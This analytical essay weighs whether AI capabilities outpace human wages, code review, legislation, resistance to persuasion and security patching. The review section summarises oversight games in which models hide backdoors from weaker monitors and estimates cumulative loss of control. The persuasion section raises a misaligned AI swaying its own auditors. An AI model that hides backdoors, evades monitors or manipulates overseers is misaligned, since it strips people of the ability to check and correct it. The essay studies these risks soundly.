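In Korinek and Suh's model, workers' wages can rise for years before they collapse. AI automates simple tasks before more complex ones, and whether wages collapse depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

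| Scenario | What AI automates | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period | Rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | Collapse sooner |
| Burst, then slow progress | Many tasks soon, the hardest much later | Collapse, then recover |

Wages collapse before machines can do everything. Let $K$ be the amount of work that machines can do and $L$ the amount that people can do. While the automated share of tasks is below $K/(K+L)$, people are the scarce input and earn more than machines would for the same work. Above that share, there are too many people for the remaining tasks, so some have to compete with machines, and wages fall to what the machines cost. If machines can do nine times as much work as people, the threshold is 90% of tasks. Building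 more machines raises the threshold, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment.

Below the turning point, workers who retrain for tasks that machines can't do move to where labour is scarce. Above it, retraining can't restore wages because there is too little human work left. The model assumes that workers switch tasks instantly and at no cost, so real workers could be in trouble well before that point.

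Rising wages and low unemployment today fit the first three scenarios, so they can't show which one we are in, but they do count against claims that mass displacement has already begun. Goldman expects little change in 2027 and a larger impact in later years, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). However, a forecaster should lose credibility each time they postpone the predicted impact.

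Other data would distinguish better between the views. Researchers could follow retrained workers for ten years and record whether employers were still hiring in their new occupations. They could also measure, in successive occupations, the delay between AI becoming able to do most of the work and employment starting to fall. If the delay stays at a decade or more, most retraining will be worthwhile. If it keeps shrinking, Narayanan and Kapoor's historical precedents will be much weaker evidence.

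Pay in jobs that AI can't do would be an early sign of which side of the turning point an economy is on. It should rise while human labour is the bottleneck, and fall if displaced workers move into those jobs faster than demand for them grows. The next recession will be another test. If employers refill AI-exposed jobs during the recovery, the losses were mostly cyclical. If output recovers but those jobs don't, the years of low unemployment will have hidden the displacement Briggs describes.

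## Human review and law-making against AI output

People still do much of the checking of AI output, and some companies already don't have enough time for it. One rate-mismatch argument is that AI output grows faster than the time people have to check it. A second is that AI changes faster than legislators can write laws for it. The two need separate treatment because a company can check only a sample, automate the checking or pay for more of it at any time, whereas a law usually stays the same for years and then changes in a day.

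### The share that people can check

Suppose AI's output doubles every six months and reviewers' hours grow by 10% a year. Output then quadruples each year. If each item takes as long to check as before, the share that people can check shrinks each year by a factor of

$$\frac{1.1}{4} = 0.275,$$

a fall of nearly three-quarters. A team that checks everything today could check 28% after one year, 8% after two and 2% after three.

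Reviewers can put off falling behind by spending more time on review, but not for long. In software, a colleague normally reads each change to the code before it goes into the product. Developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on these reviews, according to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026). If they start at 7% and give up other work to keep pace with AI output, review fills their whole week after about two years.

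Actual growth can come close to the assumed rate. Houck reports that over one year at Meta, lines per change rose 106% and changes per developer rose 51%. Multiplying these gives about 3.1 times as much code per developer, a doubling time of a little over seven months. Lines of code overstate the extra work if AI writes wordier code than people do. But reviewers were also falling behind. They got to a declining share of changes within 24 hours, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting.

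Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that companies never designed review to keep pace with writing code. Review kept pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. The problem extends beyond Meta. Woodruff says in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) that a Harvard study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms supports the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

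AI can review code too, which would undermine the independence premise. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations use AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it benefits from both answers. But an agent that misunderstood a task while writing code may well misunderstand it in the same way while reviewing.

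The evidence that AI review reduces the load on human reviewers is weak so far. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The survey could understate the benefit, because the teams with the longest queues have the most reason to try AI review. Developers found AI review more useful when their organisation set aside resources for review, when authors did more of the checking before submitting, and when reviewers focused on the most important concerns.

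*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) takes that last idea further. It proposes that people rule only on decisions, which are rare, and leave the many individual changes to automatic checks. If one change in 20 involves a decision, the reviewers' load drops 20-fold at once. But if decisions then multiply as fast as changes, the load returns to its old level in about two years and four months. As in the first section's worked example, a one-off improvement only briefly offsets a difference in growth rates. The proposal works in the long run only if decisions multiply more slowly than changes, or if people get faster at making them.

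### What a sample can find

Nobody has to read everything to learn how good it is on average. If a fraction $q$ of all items is defective and reviewers check $n$ items at random, the standard error of their estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

The formula does not include the total number of items, so with 1,000 checks and a true defect rate of 5%, the estimate will usually fall within about 1.4 percentage points of the truth whether AI produced a hundred thousand items that year or a hundred billion. Opinion pollsters rely on the same fact. A company that only wants to know whether its AI is getting more or less reliable can therefore keep the same number of reviewers indefinitely, even as the share of items they check falls towards zero.

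Rare errors are different. The chance that a random sample contains no defect at all is $(1-q)^n$, which is close to $e^{-qn}$ when $q$ is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one defect, reviewers need $e^{-qn} = 0.05$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{q} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

The table applies this to reviewers who check 10,000 items out of 10 million.

| Defect rate | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Defects in 10 million items | Chance that 10,000 checks include one |
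|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 | 1% |

If the bottom row describes a catastrophic error, such as a change that wipes a hospital's records, it will happen ten times and the reviewers will almost certainly miss every instance. If output quadruples, it will happen 40 times, and their chance of seeing even one will still be 1%. Finding no defects in a sample of 10,000 items shows, with 95% confidence, only that the defect rate is below about 3 in 10,000, so the full 10 million could still contain about 3,000 defects.

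These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every defect they look at. If they notice only half, they must check twice as many items. Checking a sample also doesn't remove defects from the unchecked items, so it protects people only if somebody uses the results to fix or withdraw the system.

When one error can do great damage, reviewers do better to check the items most likely to contain one than to check at random. Osmani has AI agents sort batches of incoming changes before looking at them. Suppose such a tool flags 1% of the 10 million items and catches nine of the ten catastrophic errors. Reviewers who spend their 10,000 checks on flagged items then have a 61% chance of finding at least one, up from 1%. But this gain depends on the tool's success rate, which is very hard to measure because there are few examples of a one-in-a-million error to test it on, and none of a new kind of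 error.

### When checking grows as fast as output

Mathematicians now have a way to check enormous amounts of AI output completely. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs.

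In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and could say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales and a team of collaborators then spent more than a decade producing a formal version.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. A person reading one line every five seconds would need about 12 working years just to read it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, running 64 threads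 (streams of calculation) at once. Another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. A proof ten times as long might need ten times as much computing, which is easy to buy.

People still have to check the statement, because a computer can confirm only that the proof establishes what somebody typed. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. But the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the typed statement is false.

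Checking the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy because it is a short definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it. Other statements are much longer. In October the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

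The software that checks proofs also needs checking. During 2026, AI became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid, and in the alternatives to it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how programmers responded by writing more independent checkers, of which there are now 36, so that a bug in one would probably not be in the others. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. He started on the problem with help from Claude on 30 July, abandoned his first approach, and had con-leche working in time for the Riemann proof less than four months later. AI progress helped to repair the weakness it had exposed, and the response took about as long as one doubling of METR's time horizon.

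Checking scales well when a short statement says exactly what counts as correct and a machine can test every step. Some software meets both conditions. A sorting program, for example, has a simple specification, and a computer can verify a proof that the program meets it. But nobody has a complete specification for a hospital's booking system, let alone good legal advice.

### Judgement that has no checker

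Choosing which research to do is a clear example of work without a specification. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the researchers were strongly confident in their judgements.

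The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from chance. Newer models have not clearly done better. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) reports a rerun in which two of these models scored near chance and one scored below it.

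The result is evidence about human review as well as AI. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%, and the 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear-cut. If experts often disagree about which proposal is better, hiring more of them may not improve decisions. Discussion did help, but it takes up reviewers' time, which is already scarce.

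Researchers can settle some disagreements of judgement by experiment, such as which of two training methods works better. But AI safety research often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, as Baig and colleagues point out, and nobody can yet check which of those forecasts are right.

Some researchers hope to use weaker, trusted AI models to supervise stronger, untrusted ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which a "Guard" tries to catch a "Houdini". In one game, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the Guard tries to pick the right one. They measured how each side's results changed with a model's general ability, then estimated how often oversight would succeed for a given gap in ability.

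Overseers generally succeeded less often as the capability gap widened, but the rate varied greatly between games. In debate, judges got better at picking the winner as they became more capable, but debaters gained no advantage from extra ability. In the game where attackers hid backdoors in code, extra ability helped attackers more than inspectors, mainly because stronger models wrote more programs that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot. At a gap where people would prefer the stronger model's answers ten times out of eleven, the estimated success rate was roughly one in ten in three of the four games and about half in debate, where a judge guessing at random would also be right half the time.

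The percentages are not forecasts, because they come from simplified games between early 2025 models that researchers had instructed to deceive. The finding that the gap in ability matters is more likely to hold outside the games. If trusted AI overseers stay a fixed number of points behind the strongest models, and extra ability helps both sides equally, oversight gets no harder over time. Human overseers hardly improve from year to year, so the gap between them and the strongest models keeps widening.

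The risk of losing control accumulates over repeated rounds of oversight. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which each round fails with probability $p$ and a single failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control after $n$ rounds is $(1-p)^n$. With a 1% failure rate, this chance falls to about half after 69 rounds, which takes almost six years with monthly rounds but only 16 months with weekly ones. Faster AI development can therefore shorten the safe period even if no single round becomes more dangerous.

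### How long AI laws have taken

Human review improves as soon as it gets more staff or better tools, but a legislature can't adjust a law a little each month. Even a bill that changes one number needs time in committee, a majority in each chamber and usually a signature, so legislators tend to save up changes and make them together. After a law passes, companies get months or years of notice before their duties begin. Lawyers have complained about this pacing problem for decades, but recent AI laws have moved at very different speeds.

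| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Duties begin | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | mid-2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6½ to 7½ years |
| Three US federal proposals | 2026 | not adopted | – | – |

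California's law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The one-year figure for California somewhat understates how long the state took to pass its law. It took almost two years, counting from the introduction of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

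The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal classified AI by use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no rules for a general-purpose model that could do both, so negotiators had to add them later. The high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July, six days before the start date, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's main reason was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The postponement took only eight months from proposal to law, so European legislators can move quickly under a deadline.

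The US Congress has passed none of the three major federal proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

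### Rules for models that don't exist yet

Comparing the speed of AI with the number of new laws can mislead, because legislators have several ways to write a law that covers a changing technology without being amended.

One option is for lawmakers to delegate. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and lets the Commission change that figure without a new Act. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give US agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

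Agencies can miss deadlines too, so Kornbluh proposes default rules that take effect if they do. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. If regulators had not set treatment standards by a certain date, companies could no longer bury the waste. The threat of this blunt ban gave both regulators and industry a reason to finish on time. But delegating to agencies has become riskier in the United States. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law and has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will.

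California's law requires companies to report serious incidents when they happen, so lawmakers do not have to predict exactly how next year's models will go wrong. This shortens the time it takes to notice a problem, which is the first part of the response lag. But officials have to read and investigate the reports, so they face the same shortage of reviewers as the software companies. Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs at the Food and Drug Administration.

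Reports are also reliable only if the companies are honest. In SiliconANGLE, Emre Kazim notes that when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons in 1972, each used its own satellites to watch the other rather than take its word. For AI, outside evaluators with access to the companies' systems could check what the companies report.

Legislators can also tie duties to a threshold, so that a new model falls under the law on the day it qualifies. Thresholds based on computing power are easy to apply but go out of date. California's is $10^{26}$ calculations. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability tenfold in two years. If a model just reached the threshold in 2026, an equally capable model in 2028 would need only a tenth as much computation and would fall outside the law. Meanwhile, the law would cover more and more models that were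 well behind the frontier.

Thresholds based on what a model can do, like Kelly's hazard levels, avoid this problem. Biologists already work this way, with stricter laboratory rules for more dangerous germs. But these thresholds require a test of whether a model has reached the level, and such tests also go out of date, as METR's earlier software tasks did.

### Two readings of the record

Several examples support scepticism about rate-mismatch arguments. California went from a veto to a signed law in one year, and the law's duties also cover models built after the governor signed it. Laws against fraud and negligence cover harm from AI without mentioning it. The EU's experience suggests that moving early has drawbacks, since its first draft did not address the technology that came to matter most and its deadline arrived before the standards were ready. As Collingridge's dilemma implies,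 legislators who wait at least know more about what they are regulating. On this view, law lags by a year or two for simple duties, and well-written duties then apply to new technology without amendment.

Kornbluh is alarmed by the same events and argues that time to control AI is running out. The US government's testing regime is voluntary, and she thinks industry's repeated promises to police itself have failed. Her evidence includes a government investigation in which staff posed as attackers and got usable plans for bombing a target and sabotaging the power grid from four leading chatbots, in under 12 hours each time.

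I think the sceptics are right about the speed of law-making and Kornbluh is right about its content. The two state laws passed quickly partly because they require little beyond disclosure. A duty to publish a safety framework stays current as models improve, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The measures that could prevent such a release have stalled in Congress, and the EU has postponed its demanding rules for high-risk uses. If this pattern holds, the response lag is short for rules that companies find easy to accept and long for those that would restrain them most.

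How much that matters depends on when the danger arrives. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. A takeover that soon would come before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures started, even if Congress passed the act this month. If serious danger is five years away, Congress could take two years to pass the act, allow the full 18 months for it to start, and still have the evaluators in place a year and a half before the danger arrives.

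## Persuasion: growing models and human opinion

Laws on AI depend on what voters and legislators believe, and AI can now argue with both. According to one rate-mismatch argument, AI models grow exponentially while human resistance to persuasion stays the same, so machines, or whoever runs them, will eventually control public opinion. Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, wrote on X in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

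The argument depends on treating three quantities as one. The computing power used to train a model has grown exponentially. The persuasive effect of a conversation, meaning how far it moves one person's opinion, may grow much more slowly. A whole population's beliefs also depend on how many people have such conversations, what else they hear and how long the effect lasts.

### What a bigger model adds

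Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has led several large experiments on how computing power affects AI persuasion. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten US policy issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 American adults. For each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, its messages moved opinion by about 2.9 percentage points more.

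Larger models were more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stuck to the assigned issue and side. The best models already did this perfectly, so the study predicted an "imminent ceiling" for written messages. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so the ceiling for written messages did not apply to conversations.

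In the 2025 study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 points to the effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). If $E$ is the effect of a conversation and $C$ the computation, then

$$E = E_0 + 1.59\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}.$$

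Now let computation grow exponentially with doubling time $d$, so that $C = C_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$. The logarithm cancels the exponential:

$$E = E_0 + \frac{1.59 \times \log_{10} 2}{d}\,t \approx E_0 + \frac{0.48}{d}\,t.$$

If computation doubles every five to six months, as it did from 2010 to 2024, the persuasive effect grows linearly, by about one point a year. GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the study, moved opinion by 10.5 points. Doubling that through size alone would take about four million times as much computation, or ten years at the same pace. Whether growth looks exponential again depends on the unit, but anyone worried about elections has good reason to measure opinion rather than computing power.

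If persuasiveness grew linearly, it would still overtake human resistance that stayed fixed, but slowly enough for people to see it coming. Even this slow growth is uncertain for the best models. Among those that companies had tuned with their own methods, a tenfold increase in size added only 0.32 points. The interval, from −1.18 to 1.85, is compatible with no gain or with the full 1.59 points.

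Other changes added as much as a large increase in size, or more.

| Change | Extra effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 times the training computation | 1.6 |
| 100 times the training computation | 3.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training open models for persuasion | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
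| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in the training OpenAI gave them afterwards. For the persuasion training, Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the user's opinion most, and the user received that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. So a group with little money can build a model about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the year before.

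Accuracy also fell as persuasiveness rose. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

These improvements make the future harder to predict than the straight line suggests. A new training method could add several points in a month, but no one has measured how often such methods arrive, so there is no growth rate to extrapolate. General ability also does not determine which model persuades best. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

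### Against debate champions and fundraisers

The strongest evidence for concern is about how persuasive AI already is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports on 6,923 people who had text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

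AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 7.2 for the best performers from a tournament among ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. Forty-three of the debaters then received eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost by about four points.

AI's advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while AI replied with 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

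This explanation also suggests that the reader's time would eventually limit the effect. At full speed, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down, and its effect was 4.2 points larger. Across the groups in the study, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that continued, another four points would require another tripling, to more than 110 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or about eight a minute. A faster model could easily produce that many, but its user would struggle to read them.

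AI also persuaded people to donate more money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI also raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A trend in one is therefore a poor guide to the other, and greater agreement on a questionnaire may not lead to any extra votes.

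Most of the change in opinion also faded. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

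These participants had all agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot with web search, voice and other standard features, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

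For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was told to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the topic fitted. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

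The researchers asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes for or against it. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden argument probably had a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

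The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, although Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the message. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested questions to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw the message.

Some people never received the message, but that explains only part of the result. After adjusting for this, the estimated effect on people who did receive it was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. A typical hidden argument included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who got more of these brief mentions were no more persuaded than those who got fewer.

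The comparison probably exaggerates how much better open persuasion works in the long run. Participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas some had last seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. If the 21-point effect faded as much as AI's effect did in the British experiments, about three points would remain after several months. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

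Participants who received the hidden arguments were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. The differences were small, and these participants did not use it less during the study. A company whose chatbot argued harder would presumably persuade more people but also alienate more.

### Getting the message to people

A rough formula connects one conversation to a whole population:

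$$\text{change in average opinion} \approx r \times E \times s.$$

Here $r$ is the share of people who have the conversation, $E$ its immediate effect, and $s$ the fraction of that effect that lasts until it matters. Suppose a campaign persuades 5% of voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot several months before an election. If the effects match those in the British experiments, average opinion shifts by 0.65 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that shift remain on election day. Doubling the persuasive effect would raise the remaining shift to about 0.2 points, and reaching half the electorate instead would raise it to almost a full point.

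Reach also varies more than persuasiveness in practice. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The number of people a chatbot reaches can grow exponentially for a while, but it has a ceiling because $r$ can't exceed 1.

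At present, few people talk politics with AI. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Politics' share of conversations did grow by about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

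Opposing messages also limit persuasion. Brewminate describes an experiment in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters by almost four points, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters by just over two. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about ten points. American voters may have been harder to move because they had already heard a lot about both candidates. If both campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots on similar numbers of people, their effects should largely cancel out.

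Distrust of machines protects people from AI persuasion less than one might hope. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person.

There are ways around these limits. Software can hold millions of conversations at once, so a campaign no longer needs thousands of skilled volunteers. Companies with popular chatbots already have an audience that returns every day. A chatbot could also bring up politics unprompted, although users and journalists may notice. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which soon made the news. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch subtler attempts by regularly asking chatbots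 the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

Long relationships are the least tested route. People who trusted the chatbot in the American experiment seemed to shift more than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. Twelve weeks is short compared with the years someone might spend confiding in a personal assistant. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and their own participants were all talking to strangers.

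### The version that survives

The best estimates show AI's persuasive power growing slowly and linearly with computing power, not exponentially. A more modest argument holds up better, which is that AI already persuades better than experts in writing, that small groups can afford to use it, and that its influence will depend mainly on how many people talk to it about politics and who decides what it argues. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI will durably change public opinion on a large scale. They expect the greatest political effects where AI lets weaker groups produce and monitor content, and where governments that control its development build their own version of events into it.

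Equal access would not remove the second danger. If every campaign relied on the same few models, the companies that own them could tilt an election by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A one-point shift would be enough to decide a close one. In the American experiment, the estimate of the hidden argument's effect was too uncertain to rule out a shift of that size.

The limits on reach also matter much less when the audience is small. An AI that wanted to avoid a restriction would have to convince only the few employees who decide whether to impose it, not the public, and those employees may already spend hours a day working with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the people who audit AI systems among those whom a system with the wrong goals might try to influence. None of these experiments tested persuasion on such people. Their expertise might make them harder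 to persuade than paid survey participants, but they could not ignore the AI, because their job is to read what it writes.

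## Computer security: finding flaws and fixing them

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let outsiders read private data or take over a machine. According to the security version of the rate-mismatch argument, AI finds these flaws exponentially faster while people fix them at a steady pace, so attackers will have more and more ways in. *Offense Scales With Compute. Defense Doesn't*, a post on the blog of the security company Defendermate, argues that attackers adopt new AI tools at once, while defenders wait for purchasing, compliance reviews and permission to hire. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a similar argument about cost, saying that better models make each attack cheaper while defenders still pay people to investigate every alert.

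But a program's owner can run the same AI search that an attacker can, so the outcome also depends on how quickly defenders act on what it finds.

### What the 2026 counts measure

Security researchers and companies list publicly reported flaws in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). It gained 48,196 entries in 2025, according to Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat*. The 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). That was well above the median forecast of 59,427 for the year that FIRST (2026), an association of security response teams, gave in February, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST's forecast for 2025 had been off by only about 7.5%.

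A CVE entry shows that somebody found and reported a flaw, which is usually the first step towards fixing it. The number of flaws attackers use is a better measure of danger. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a list of those flaws, and Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, divides the number added to the list in each half-year by the number of CVEs published in the same period. This ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. It isn't quite the share of new flaws that attackers use, because many flaws on the list are older.

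If attackers use a constant 1.4% of published flaws, doubling the total from 50,000 to 100,000 a year doubles the number they use from 700 to 1,400. Up to June, however, the share was falling, because published flaws rose by 45% from one half-year to the next while additions to the list rose by only 10%, to 495. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) still put the share near 1.4%. If that is right, attackers had used about 1,400 flaws by mid-November, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added in all of 2025. Most of that increase would have come after June.

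Google's figures also show an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers used 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate two-thirds higher. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives the growth as almost 100%, presumably for a different comparison. Google's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, so the two totals aren't comparable.

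Some of Garrity's data are reassuring. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, so AI-found flaws seem no more dangerous than others. But the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list fell from 120 days to 80, and Garrity warns that evidence of attacks often surfaces months late.

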